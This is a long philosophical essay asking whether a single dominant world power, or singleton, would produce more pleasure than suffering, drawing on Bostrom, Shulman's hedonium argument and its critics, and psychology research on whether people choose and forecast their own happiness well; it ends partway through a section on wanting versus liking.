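# Whether a Single Dominant Future Power Would Create More Happiness than Suffering

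## The question, the idea of a singleton, and the argument for optimism

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and nobody can overthrow it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and people who write about the long-term future use it for one form that civilisation might eventually take. The question is whether the beings living under such a power would, taken together, feel more pleasure than suffering. Some writers are quite confident that they would. They expect that whoever or whatever ruled would share enough ordinary human values to prefer happiness to misery, and would have the means to act on that preference.

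The question matters because the future could contain a very large number of beings. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that nearly all the expected good or bad in humanity's future lies in scenarios where humans or their descendants settle space, because those scenarios contain most of the beings we should expect to exist. If a single power decided how those beings lived, the balance of pleasure and suffering would depend very heavily on that power.

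### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the ruling agency two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A plain word for such an agency is "controller". A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. Several singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

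Bostrom's examples of a singleton are more varied than the phrase "world government" suggests. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be one. So could a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity were strong enough to thwart its plans, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it could dominate the world. Bostrom also describes two cases with no ruler in the usual sense. In the first, all sufficiently advanced people and cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values, and those values and everyone who holds them would together make up the agency. In the second, a moral code that requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment might spread until it covered the world, because once enough people had adopted it and could check on one another, the holdouts would do better by joining. If the code is also prescriptive enough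 to make world society pursue goals in a coordinated way, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

A singleton also doesn't have to feel like one to its inhabitants. It could contain many independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants could elect its leaders. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. For Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, uses a looser test on its topic page for singletons, requiring that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

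The definition does not specify what the controller wants. An agency could have both powers whether it loved animals, despised them or never thought about them. Bostrom says explicitly that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". Unified control alone therefore gives no reason to expect happiness or misery, and an optimist needs a separate premise about the controller's values.

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom thinks this more likely true than not. Part of the case is historical. People have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions, and a single order would continue the trend. This is fairly weak evidence, since every step so far has stopped short of a single top-level authority. The other part is technological. Better surveillance, reliable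 lie detection or a decisive lead in artificial intelligence could let one agency get ahead and stay ahead, although Bostrom grants that wider use of cryptography could work against centralised control. A reader who doubts the hypothesis can still ask whether a singleton, if one formed, would create more pleasure than suffering.

Bostrom's view of a singleton's stability bears directly on the answer. He thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable, because surveillance and mind control could stop internal challengers from ever emerging. A bad state today can lose people to emigration or fall behind its neighbours, but a singleton would face no such outside pressure. Whatever values its controller held at lock-in (the point after which nobody can change the values or institutions that steer civilisation) might then govern everything that came later.

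### Net experience and welfare

In this discussion, pleasure means any experience that feels good to the one who has it, from ecstasy to quiet contentment, and suffering means any experience that feels bad. Net experience is the total pleasure minus the total suffering of every being that can feel, whether a person, a farmed fish or a mind running on a computer.

Subtracting suffering from happiness requires a common scale, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* describes two conflicting intuitions. The pleasures of a warm bath and a good joke seem to have little in common as feelings, yet people compare such things all the time and trade them against pains. The paper's solution, "dimensionalism", treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single hedonic dimension. If something like that is right, a total above or below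 zero makes sense. Otherwise, some mixtures of pleasure and pain may have no definite total, and the question would have an answer only when nearly all the experience is of one kind.

Net experience is also narrower than welfare, which is how well a life goes for the being who lives it. There are three main theories of welfare.

Under hedonism, welfare depends only on experience. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, defines hedonism as the claim that pleasure is the only thing intrinsically good for an individual, and pain the only thing intrinsically bad. Friendship and knowledge matter to a hedonist only because of how they make someone feel.

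On the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Feelings count when the person cares about them, as most people do. But people can also want things they will never experience, such as for their grandchildren to flourish after their death. On the simplest form of the theory, their life still goes better if that wish comes true.

Objective-list theories hold that several goods benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement, usually alongside pleasure. *Lopsided Lives* (2017) gives the standard motivation for these theories by comparing two lives that contain equal pleasure, one of which has far more of the other goods. Hedonism implies that the two lives go equally well, but most people feel that the life with more of the other goods goes better.

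The same life can be very good on one theory and bad on another. A mathematician might spend forty miserable years proving one theorem and still choose the same life again. That life is bad according to hedonism, but it may be very good according to the preference theory, and on an objective list theory the achievement has to be weighed against the misery. A civilisation full of such people could have high welfare on the last two theories even if its net experience were negative. These differences also complicate comparisons between authors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz define welfare broadly, to include satisfied preferences and "complex values" as well as pleasure and pain, so when they expect the future to be good, they do not quite mean that its net experience will be positive.

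### Above zero is not near the best

Suppose a controller uses one billionth of its resources to create blissful minds and the rest to build monuments that feel nothing. Net experience is positive, but by the standards of someone who wanted a universe full of joy, the controller has wasted almost everything. If the monuments need builders who can suffer, the total might fall below zero, but the loss relative to the ideal would hardly grow, because nearly all of the possible joy was already missing.

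So even if a controller would fall far short of the best possible future, perhaps because its values differ subtly from ours, suffering would not necessarily prevail. Nor would a positive total mean that the future was anywhere near as good as it could be. Writers easily confuse the two claims because "a good future" can mean either one with more happiness than suffering or one close to the best possible.

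Expectation is also different from likelihood. Suppose a singleton has one chance in ten of producing a net 100 units of pleasure and nine chances in ten of producing a net 5 units of suffering. The expected total is 10 minus 4.5, or plus 5.5, even though the outcome is negative nine times out of ten. People who call the future positive "in expectation" are claiming only that the expected total is above zero. Zero stands for a universe with no feeling in it, which may not be the real alternative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if humanity disappeared, another species, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead.

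### The argument in premises

A comment under John Halstead's post *The asymmetry and the far future*, published on the EA Forum around 2017, gives a compact version of the argument for optimism. The post discusses the view that adding miserable lives makes the world worse but adding happy lives does not make it better. Halstead finds this view implausible, but argues that anyone who holds it should regard the far future as astronomically bad, since even a very low rate of failure at preventing bad lives would leave an enormous number of them. A reader remarked that the future might be negative even on classical utilitarianism, which counts happy lives as making the world better, and complained that Bostrom and others seem to assume that future lives will mostly be good. The optimistic comment responds to that complaint and received no reply.

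The commenter first lists some reasons for hope: rising welfare, fewer wars, more egalitarian movements, an expected end to scarcity and factory farming, and growing wisdom. The commenter then gives a two-sentence argument about a singleton. Written out step by step, the argument is as follows.

1. A unit of pleasure counts for as much as an equal unit of suffering counts against.
2. Pleasure and pain cost about the same to produce.
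3. A singleton's values would correlate with the relevant human values.
4. Those human values favour pleasure over pain.
5. The controller's values determine how much pleasure and pain there is.
6. Therefore a singleton would produce much more pleasure than pain.

The commenter addresses the argument to "symmetric" utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, and states the premises about resources and correlation outright. The other two premises are unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without them. For the claim about resources, the commenter links to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. As Knutsson objects, Shulman's thesis leaves out the possibility that hardware for producing pain takes fewer resources to build.

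This is an informal remark, and it would be unfair to judge it as a paper. Brauner and Grosse-Holz supply much of what it lacks. They ask how the preferences of future agents will compare with the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. The two could be parallel, meaning that future agents want what we would want; anti-parallel, meaning that they value exactly what we would disvalue; or orthogonal, meaning that they care about things that leave us indifferent. There are so many possible preferences that an exact reversal of ours would be a strange coincidence, whereas orthogonal preferences would not. Agents who reflect may well come to agree with us, at least in part. On this reasoning, the future will contain many more attempts to create happiness than attempts to create misery.

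That is a decent reason to think the correlation will be positive. But the commenter concludes that there will be *much* more pleasure than pain, and a positive correlation doesn't guarantee that there will be any more pleasure than pain at all. In a hypothetical case, a controller wants factory output and also cares about experience, and it scores each plan by adding the two together. The factories run on digital minds that can suffer.

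| Plan | Output | Net experience | Controller's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factories with some care for the workers | 100 | −10 | 90 |
| Run the factories with no care for them | 100 | −200 | −100 |
| Run no factories | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the three plans, the controller's scores correlate strongly with net experience, with a coefficient of about 0.86. The controller avoids the worst plan, but it still picks a world with more suffering than pleasure because it wants the output. It would keep doing so unless it gave experience more than ten times as much weight. Its concern for the workers makes the world better than an indifferent controller might have made it. Whether pleasure outweighs suffering depends on how strong that concern is and how much the controller's other aims harm the beings who serve them.

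An optimist can fairly reply that a real controller would have more than three plans. It could keep the factories and spend a little of the output on creating happy minds, which might easily make up for the 10 units lost. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make roughly this argument. They also concede that harmful side-effects might outweigh the intended good, and claim a positive expected value on a majority of welfare-based moral views, though not an overwhelming one. The commenter is "very" confident, which the argument as it stands does not justify.

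### Where different controllers put the argument under strain

The strength of the argument depends on who is in charge. An AI with its own goals most clearly challenges the premise that a singleton's values would correlate with human ones. If its goals are unrelated to ours, it has no reason to create pleasure or pain for their own sake, so the balance depends on how much of each it causes as a side effect. A person who commands an obedient superintelligence does have human values, but that person may be vengeful even if most people want others to be happy.

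A world government that gives people what they want is much closer to the optimist's picture. The weak point is the step from human values to pleasure, because people want many things besides feeling good, and some of those things make them or others feel worse. The government's values may also match ours so closely that they include our neglect of other beings. People who care little about animals would presumably choose a government that cares little about animals, and beings with no say would benefit from human values only as far as those values extend to them. A controller that reflects before acting might correct this neglect, but it might also reason its way to aims that have little to do with pleasure, so we could infer less about its final values from its starting ones.

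When many powers compete, no one is in control, and it is doubtful that anyone's values determine the total amount of happiness and suffering. Competition could produce minds and working conditions that none of the competitors would have chosen.

The argument is strongest if the controller deliberately devotes some of its resources to creating pleasure and none to creating pain. Disputes about its values then mostly stop mattering, and the main task is to compare how much pleasure those resources produce with how much suffering results from everything else the controller does.

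## A controller that spends some of its resources on pleasure

The optimist's premise about resources comes from Carl Shulman's 2012 blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* The post is for hedonistic utilitarians, who judge the future by its net experience and might wonder what the universe would lose if an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow. Shulman considers how a civilisation spread across the galaxy might use its energy. He doesn't mention singletons, but in a singleton the controller would largely decide how that energy is used.

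### From energy to a total

Shulman first argues that ordinary life produces very little feeling for the energy available. The Sun gives off vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses, and animal nervous systems use only part of life's share. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform about 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain perhaps 10¹⁷. One star could therefore run about 10²⁵ minds of human complexity, a million billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ biological people living around it. If minds running on computers can feel at all, biological life would account for very little of the total feeling, even if these estimates are wrong by several powers of ten.

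Simulated humans would still be a wasteful way to make pleasure. A human brain also handles balance and grammar and recognises faces, and engineers who wanted only pleasure could leave most of that out. Shulman calls a lump of mature computing hardware "computronium". He calls computronium "hedonium" if it is optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" if it is optimised in the same way for pain. Bostrom used "hedonium" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* page. Some people say "utilitronium" instead, sometimes meaning matter optimised for whatever is ultimately valuable, which might be satisfied preferences.

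Shulman thinks that computronium doing any other job would matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium. If so, we can ignore everything else and approximate the total like this:

> net experience ≈ (energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

H is the number of units of pleasure ("hedons") that hedonium produces per joule, and D is the number of units of pain ("dolors") that dolorium produces per joule.

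Shulman expects by default, "by symmetry", that H = D. Pleasure may need to be open to conscious reflection, or connected with memory and decision-making, but then pain needs this too. If H and D are equal, the total is positive whenever the civilisation makes more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman says that "even quite weak benevolence" could be enough for that, and so could a few pleasure-seekers who turned themselves, or copies of themselves, into hedonium.

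### A worked example

Suppose a controller spends 1% of its energy on hedonium, 0.1% on dolorium and the rest on other things. It might make dolorium because it is cruel, to punish someone or to carry out a threat. If H = D, the balance is 1% minus 0.1%, or 0.9% of the maximum, which is the pleasure that would exist if all the energy went to hedonium.

The table shows how this changes with different assumptions. The last column gives the average net suffering per joule that everything else would have to contain to bring the total down to zero.

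| Energy on hedonium | Energy on dolorium | D ÷ H | Balance, as share of maximum | Break-even suffering in the rest, as share of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.9% | 0.91% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | none | any | 1% | 1.01% |
| 0.01% | none | any | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Pain would have to be ten times as energy-efficient as pleasure to cancel out the controller's tenfold preference for hedonium, which is a fairly comfortable margin. The margin against suffering in everything else the controller runs is harder to judge, because it depends on what "orders of magnitude" means. Suppose all of the remaining 98.9% runs working minds that suffer at one hundredth of the rate at which hedonium produces pleasure. Their suffering equals 0.989% of the maximum, which makes the total slightly negative. At one thousandth of the rate, their suffering equals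 only about 0.1%, and the total is comfortably positive.

The remaining energy probably would not all go to suffering minds. Much of it would go to things that feel nothing, and many working minds might enjoy their lives. If a tenth of the remainder ran minds that suffered at 5% of hedonium's rate, the total would still be about 0.4% of the maximum. But the less a controller spends on hedonium, the less suffering it takes to cancel the benefit. If it spends one part in ten thousand, the total is positive only if the rest of its civilisation is almost free of net suffering, or if hedonium is thousands of times more efficient than a working mind.

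A weak desire to create happiness can therefore outweigh an even weaker desire to cause suffering, but it might not outweigh the suffering that a whole economy causes as a side effect. No one yet knows how much more pleasure hedonium would produce than a working mind using the same resources. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that nobody has built hedonium, tried to build it or even drawn up a blueprint.

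### Why pain seems stronger

Human experience doesn't suggest that H equals D. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, remarks that most of us wouldn't endure torture in exchange for any single emotional event of the same length. Shulman answers that our feelings reflect what helped our ancestors reproduce. An animal that dies loses all its future offspring at once, which is far more than it can gain from a single act of mating.

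*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the same comparison second by second. A few moments in a fire can cripple or kill. A single meal matters much less because starvation takes weeks, and a minute of mating produces very few children on average. If stronger feelings drive stronger efforts, natural selection may well have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. But engineers could make a pleasure as rewarding as the worst torment is bad, and leave out the boredom and tolerance that reduce human enjoyment.

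A footnote in Groff and Ng's *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019) supports part of this. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which might suggest that brains need fewer resources to produce suffering than enjoyment. Groff and Ng reply that apparent losses in the wild more often threaten survival, so animals should be more averse to losses even if suffering and enjoyment take exactly the same amount of resources to produce. The evidence is therefore consistent with equal resource requirements, but also with some unequal ones.

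These explanations remove one reason for thinking that D is larger than H, but they don't show that the two are equal. Magnus Vinding complains in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* that Shulman never justifies the words "by symmetry". Vinding mentions the Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If that view is right, no experience is better than neutral, so H is zero and no amount of hedonium could make up for a single joule of dolorium.

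Tomasik comes closer to providing the missing justification, even though he gives moral priority to preventing suffering. He compares pain and pleasure component by component. Pain makes an animal avoid things, and pleasure makes it seek them. Both affect learning, create strong memories and prompt thoughts about how to end or prolong the experience. For most of these components, a designer could get the pleasant version by "flipping the sign" of the painful one. The hormones and bodily changes involved in pain and pleasure aren't such close opposites, but they probably aren't most of what makes suffering bad.

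Tomasik also notes that it is hard to say where the neutral point between pleasure and suffering lies. Imagine a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If we set the neutral point at 0.5, rewards above that count as pleasure, but if we set it at 1, the program suffers whenever it gets less than the maximum. We measure both H and D from the neutral point, so the symmetry depends on a choice that looks arbitrary, at least for simple programs.

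### Whether pleasure needs rarer states

In the comments on Shulman's post, a reader called gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we might expect more mental states to be painful than pleasant. Gwern thought neuroscience supported this, because it is easy to cause horrific pain by stimulating peripheral nerves but hard to induce pleasure. If pleasure requires rare and highly ordered states, it will take more energy to create and maintain than pain does. This argument is about physics, so it would apply to designed minds as well as evolved ones.

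Shulman agrees that a working body is more ordered than a damaged one. But evolution attached pain to damage, and he sees no need for engineers to copy that arrangement. He also explains why nerves connect more directly to pain than to pleasure. Damage often has an obvious location, such as a spot under severe pressure, so a direct connection from that spot to pain is useful, while good things are harder for a body to identify.

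Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, agrees with gwern about animals. There are more ways for an organism to need correction than to be just right, so background states such as hunger and fear will tend to be unpleasant. But Gloor also notes that an animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, whereas an animal in chronic bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive. We would therefore expect very little lasting bliss in nature, even if producing it took few resources. On hedonium, Shulman seems to have the stronger argument.

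gwern's last comment is harder to dismiss. Suppose a mind cares about the outside world and has accurate information about it. To make that mind feel that things are going well, someone has to make them go well, which takes far more energy than adjusting a value in its memory. Hedonium avoids the expense because it needn't know anything about the world. A controller that thought happiness worthless unless it rested on the truth would have to pay the full price.

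### What the units are

Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that there is anything definite to compare. Suppose someone asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and calls the units "fearons" and "pridons". Nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and Knutsson thinks hedons and dolors leave us in a similar position. One proposed unit is the just noticeable difference, roughly the smallest change in feeling that a subject can detect. People could perhaps report these for moderate pleasures and pains, but it is much less clear what one would be in a fish, let alone in optimised hardware. Counting noticeable differences might also seem a poor way to measure suffering, since a machine that produced as many as possible might not be suffering especially badly.

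Shulman does cite as evidence the choices agents make and the number of neurons, or their equivalents, involved in pleasure and pain. Knutsson replies that we can't count neurons per unit of pleasure until we know what the unit is. He also asks how existing choices, presumably those of humans and other animals, could show that future hardware will be equally efficient at producing pleasure and pain.

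H and D also don't measure how intense pleasure and pain can be. They are rates, which Knutsson compares to miles per hour. If mild pleasures were the most efficient to produce, hedonium would consist of an enormous number of them. Even if H = D, the most intense pain could be far more intense than the most intense pleasure.

The dimensionalism of *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* offers a partial defence of H = D, since it puts pleasure and pain on one scale. But moving equal distances along that scale might still take different amounts of energy. Someone could choose units that make H = D true by definition, but then the equation would not show how much dolorium it takes to outweigh a given amount of hedonium in any sense we care about.

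The formula also assumes that a billion copies of an experience count a billion times as much as one. Some people reject this, including a commenter on Michael Dickens's *Will Welfareans get to experience the future*. Dickens replies that the experiences needn't be identical, because there may be enough possible experiences to fill the accessible universe with, say, 10⁴⁰ beings who all feel different things, with the worst experience only a little worse than the best. If that is possible for pleasure, it is presumably possible for pain, so doubts about copying don't clearly favour either side.

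Shulman offers H = D only as a default, and uncertainty about it can change the expected total. Suppose someone is 90% confident that H = D in the worked example, but thinks there is a 10% chance that dolorium is a hundred times as efficient as the example assumes. The expected balance falls from 0.9% to about −0.1% of the original maximum. If they are instead 80% confident in equality and also give a 10% chance to hedonium being a hundred times as efficient, the expected balance rises to almost 10%, because the controller makes ten times as much hedonium as dolorium. Doubt about symmetry therefore weakens the optimist's case only if the reasons for it mostly favour pain, as they do at present. gwern's argument and the Epicurean view both count against pleasure, and Knutsson adds that hardware for pain might be easier to design. There is no comparable set of arguments that pleasure takes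 fewer resources to produce. This is a reason to be less than "very" confident in Shulman's default, though it doesn't refute it.

### Futures with a lot of both

Hedonic Treader, another commenter on Shulman's post, argued that hedonium and dolorium would tend to occur in the same futures. If powerful groups want hedonium, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to make dolorium. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure or pain, there is little reason to make either. Open competition would also favour those who put their resources into reproducing themselves. Hedonic Treader concluded that hedonium and dolorium "may not dominate the expected utility of a big future after all".

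The correlation alone has no effect on the expected balance. Suppose the controller makes hedonium and dolorium in the proportions of the worked example in half of all futures, and makes neither in the other half. The expected balance is 0.45% of the maximum. It would be the same if the two substances always appeared in separate futures, provided the average amount of each stayed the same. The expectation would change if the desire for hedonium caused the creation of dolorium that nobody would otherwise have made. This causal link should be weaker in a singleton, because a secure controller has no internal rivals that could threaten it, although it might still meet a distant civilisation that could.

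Hedonic Treader's conclusion is more damaging than the correlation. In the half of futures with no hedonium or dolorium, Shulman's formula gives a total of zero, so whether those futures contain more happiness than suffering depends entirely on what the formula leaves out.

### Whether a controller would want hedonium

Dickens wants hedonium to exist, but he prefers to call such beings "Welfareans" because "hedonium" sounds like a substance rather than someone who matters. He guesses that only "a tiny subset of crazy people" would spend their resources on making them. Most people don't want to fill all of space with anything, which might leave plenty of room for Welfareans. But some will want to spread their descendants or their religion as widely as possible, and Dickens expects them to crowd the Welfareans out. He concludes that the future will be less than 1% as good as it could have been.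 He means this as a gloomy forecast, but a 1% share was enough for a positive total in the worked example.

Many people don't want hedonium. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* recounts a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than the real thing. The writer agreed that this was possible and resolved never to take them. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* objects that maximised pleasure might look nothing like a happy life. The post treats experiencing moments in order and planning for the future as a core part of living a life, and hedonium might involve neither. One of Dickens's commenters, who is sympathetic to hedonism, expects that such beings wouldn't need to age, learn or grow tired of anything. A controller with ordinary human values might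 well decide that hedonium isn't worth creating.

People who would hate a universe full of hedonium may still be willing to have some made. *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* proposes sending out probes at close to the speed of light to turn unthinking matter into hedonium, perhaps sparing any solar system that contains life. One commenter objects to giving up 99.9999% of the universe and would like much of it to become art, culture and diverse conscious beings, but is happy for the proposer to make hedonium with their own share, or to trade. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* also rejects filling the universe with it, but says we should make lots if doing so takes few resources and no major sacrifices. This position is very close to the weak benevolence Shulman had in mind.

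peterbarnett, in *peterbarnett's shortform*, suggests that dividing things up might be better for everyone than a compromise. Those who want optimised flourishing would optimise their own share completely, and other groups would do as they liked with theirs, under rules against extreme suffering. A world government with many citizens could arrange this. A controller that answered to nobody would have less reason to, and would probably make hedonium only if it wanted some itself.

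Even a sympathetic controller might consider 1% of its resources a large sacrifice if it could always find a use for more energy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans with 0.01% of the resources of a digital economy might do 90% as well as they would with all of them, in which case generosity would require little sacrifice. *Questions about and Objections to “Sharing the World with Digital Minds”* criticizes them for not explaining why. The obvious explanation is that people who already have a great deal gain little from having more, but Bostrom had earlier doubted that this would remain true. In *Astronomical Waste* he suggested that people might use extra resources to lengthen their lives and expand their minds, with no clear point at which the benefits would diminish.

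If the controller makes no hedonium and no dolorium, the total could still be positive. Suppose it spends 20% of its energy on contented minds that feel pleasure at 1% of hedonium's rate, 5% on workers who suffer at 5% of hedonium's rate, and the rest on things that feel nothing. The contented minds add 0.2% of the maximum possible pleasure and the workers subtract 0.25%, so the total is slightly negative. If the workers suffered a quarter less, it would be slightly positive.

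## A world government that gives people what they want

Most optimists probably imagine the controller as a democratic world republic. Its citizens elect it, nobody can overthrow it, and it spends its wealth on giving them what they want. Few people want hedonium, so the republic makes little or none. The balance of pleasure and suffering then depends mostly on how people feel when they get what they ask for.

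### When satisfied people are happy people

The optimist's argument works only if the citizens' values track welfare, meaning that acting on those values reliably raises welfare, even if welfare isn't the stated aim. If we measure welfare by experience, whether values track welfare depends on four conditions.

1. The beings whose lives the government affects are the ones whose values it counts.
2. They can predict what will make them feel well.
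3. They want to feel well, strongly enough that this usually wins when it conflicts with their other aims.
4. The link between their wants and their feelings survives when a very powerful government acts on those wants.

The first condition fails for farm animals, and perhaps for minds running on computers, but it holds among the voters themselves.

A republic also has to combine its citizens' wants, and it can do this badly even if every citizen wants only pleasure and predicts it perfectly. Suppose a policy would give 60% of voters one unit of pleasure each and take two units from each of the other 40%. It would pass, and the average citizen would end up 0.2 units worse off. The losers would do better to pay the winners to give up the policy, since averaged over all citizens, the losses come to 0.8 units and the gains to only 0.6. A government that lets people bargain over policies will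 therefore tend to produce more happiness than one that only counts votes.

### Whether people choose what they expect to enjoy

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices. The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One scenario was a choice between two jobs. The first pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000 but has unusual hours that allow only about 6 hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier.

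Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements mostly ran in one direction, as these examples show.

| Option A or option B | Respondents | Expected A to be happier, chose B | Expected B to be happier, chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | US adults | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more pay | Denver patients | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more pay | Cornell students | 23% | 1% |
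| Follow a passion or a practical career | Cornell students | 35% | 3% |
| A more social college or a more selective one | Cornell students | 22% | 3% |
| Apple or orange | Cornell students | 3% | 2% |

The Cornell figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness. The fruit scenario served as a check on the method, because nobody has much reason to pick an apple except to enjoy it. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier.

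The 83% is not a rate for human life in general, because Benjamin and colleagues deliberately chose some scenarios in which something other than happiness might matter. But they built others to resemble the decisions that students listed as the most important in their lives, and agreement was lowest in those. Asking the same person both questions may also have exaggerated the gap. When separate groups answered them, the average difference in the share favouring an option fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

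The Cornell students also rated each option on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was still by far the best predictor of what they chose. Alone, it explained 38% of the variation in their choices, while the other eleven aspects together explained 21% and all twelve explained 41%. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a 0.46-point rise in the strength of the choice. The corresponding rise was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

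Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so the same four economists then studied a real one. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. Students think about this decision for months, and the matching system gives them good reason to rank honestly. A programme's prestige and how well it suited their partner affected their rankings more than they affected their forecasts of their own happiness. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, the rankings matched expected happiness or life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time, and Benjamin believes that the students who ranked otherwise did so on purpose.

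Other evidence suggests that most people do try to maximise their well-being. Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2015), in *Do people seek to maximize their subjective well-being?*, asked people to score their well-being and then to think of changes in their lives that would raise the score. Someone who cares about many other things should find this easy, because they could give up some of those things to feel better. Close to 90% of respondents appeared to be maximising their score already. But a person might fail to think of an improvement because they lack imagination or have few options, so the test may count too many people as maximisers. Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016) also report that people will accept lower well-being for a while to help their families or their own future. Many apparent conflicts between happiness and other goals may therefore be investments in later happiness.

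A larger survey, of nearly 13,000 people, found more willingness to trade. *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) found that people would give up some happiness for better health, more income, family, education or career success. Respondents cared a great deal about health as well as happiness, and less about income and careers.

These studies also use several meanings of happiness. Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life, and someone can be satisfied with a life that contains many unpleasant hours. Among the Denver patients, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11% of the time, and with expected feelings during a typical week 17% of the time. Fleurbaey and Schwandt likewise found that life satisfaction fits what people maximise better than felt happiness does. The UCLA Anderson Review quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who came to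 think that people want "to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives", and that this leads in a quite different direction from seeking happiness. The optimist's claim is therefore better supported for life satisfaction than for feelings, but the argument needs it to hold for feelings, because net experience is a sum of feelings.

### Whether people know what they will enjoy

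Choosing what one expects to enjoy only helps if the expectation is right. Psychologists call such predictions "affective forecasts", and for years mostly reported that people get them wrong. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) lists some standard findings. People overestimate how long they will suffer after a break-up and how happy a higher income will make them. When they imagine a holiday, they picture the sunset but overlook the sunburn. They also don't foresee how quickly they will get used to things.

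More recent evidence on how well people predict their feelings is more favorable. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, call the general claim that people misjudge the intensity of their feelings "too simple", since some studies find overestimates, some underestimates and some accurate forecasts. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 adults in Australia nine times a day for a week to rate their feelings from 0 to 100. Each evening the participants also predicted their feelings for the next day. On average they overestimated the next day's good feelings by about 3 points and its bad feelings by about 6. Their forecasts for the whole week were less accurate. They expected bad feelings to average 40 but reported an average of 24.

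To choose well, though, people only need to rank their options correctly. Someone who overestimates both options by ten points will still pick the better one. Moeck and colleagues found that people could tell better days from worse ones in advance, but only weakly. When people expected their good feelings to be ten points higher than usual, those feelings were only about three points higher.

Carlson and colleagues studied 178 medical students awaiting their hospital placements. They found that the students predicted how intense their happiness would be better than how often they would feel it or how long it would last. The students also said they had relied most on intensity when ranking hospitals. Carlson and colleagues consider this good news, because people rely on the forecasts they make best. It is less encouraging for net experience, which is the sum of feelings over time. A doctor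 who correctly predicts a thrilling evening when the results arrive but misjudges the following five years has predicted only a tiny part of that sum.

All these forecasts concerned familiar things such as exams, holidays and ordinary weeks. A very powerful government could offer new senses, redesigned moods or lives lasting thousands of years, and nobody has experienced these. It could also let people try a new way of living for a month, record how they felt and let them go back. If it did, its citizens might eventually forecast their feelings better than we do.

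### Wanting without liking

People sometimes want things that they know give them little pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains this by separating "wanting", a reward's pull on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. He and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' reward circuits. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues, as healthy rats do. Mice genetically altered to have extra dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly but showed no sign of enjoying it more. Berridge thinks that drug addiction works similarly in people, with the craving growing while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

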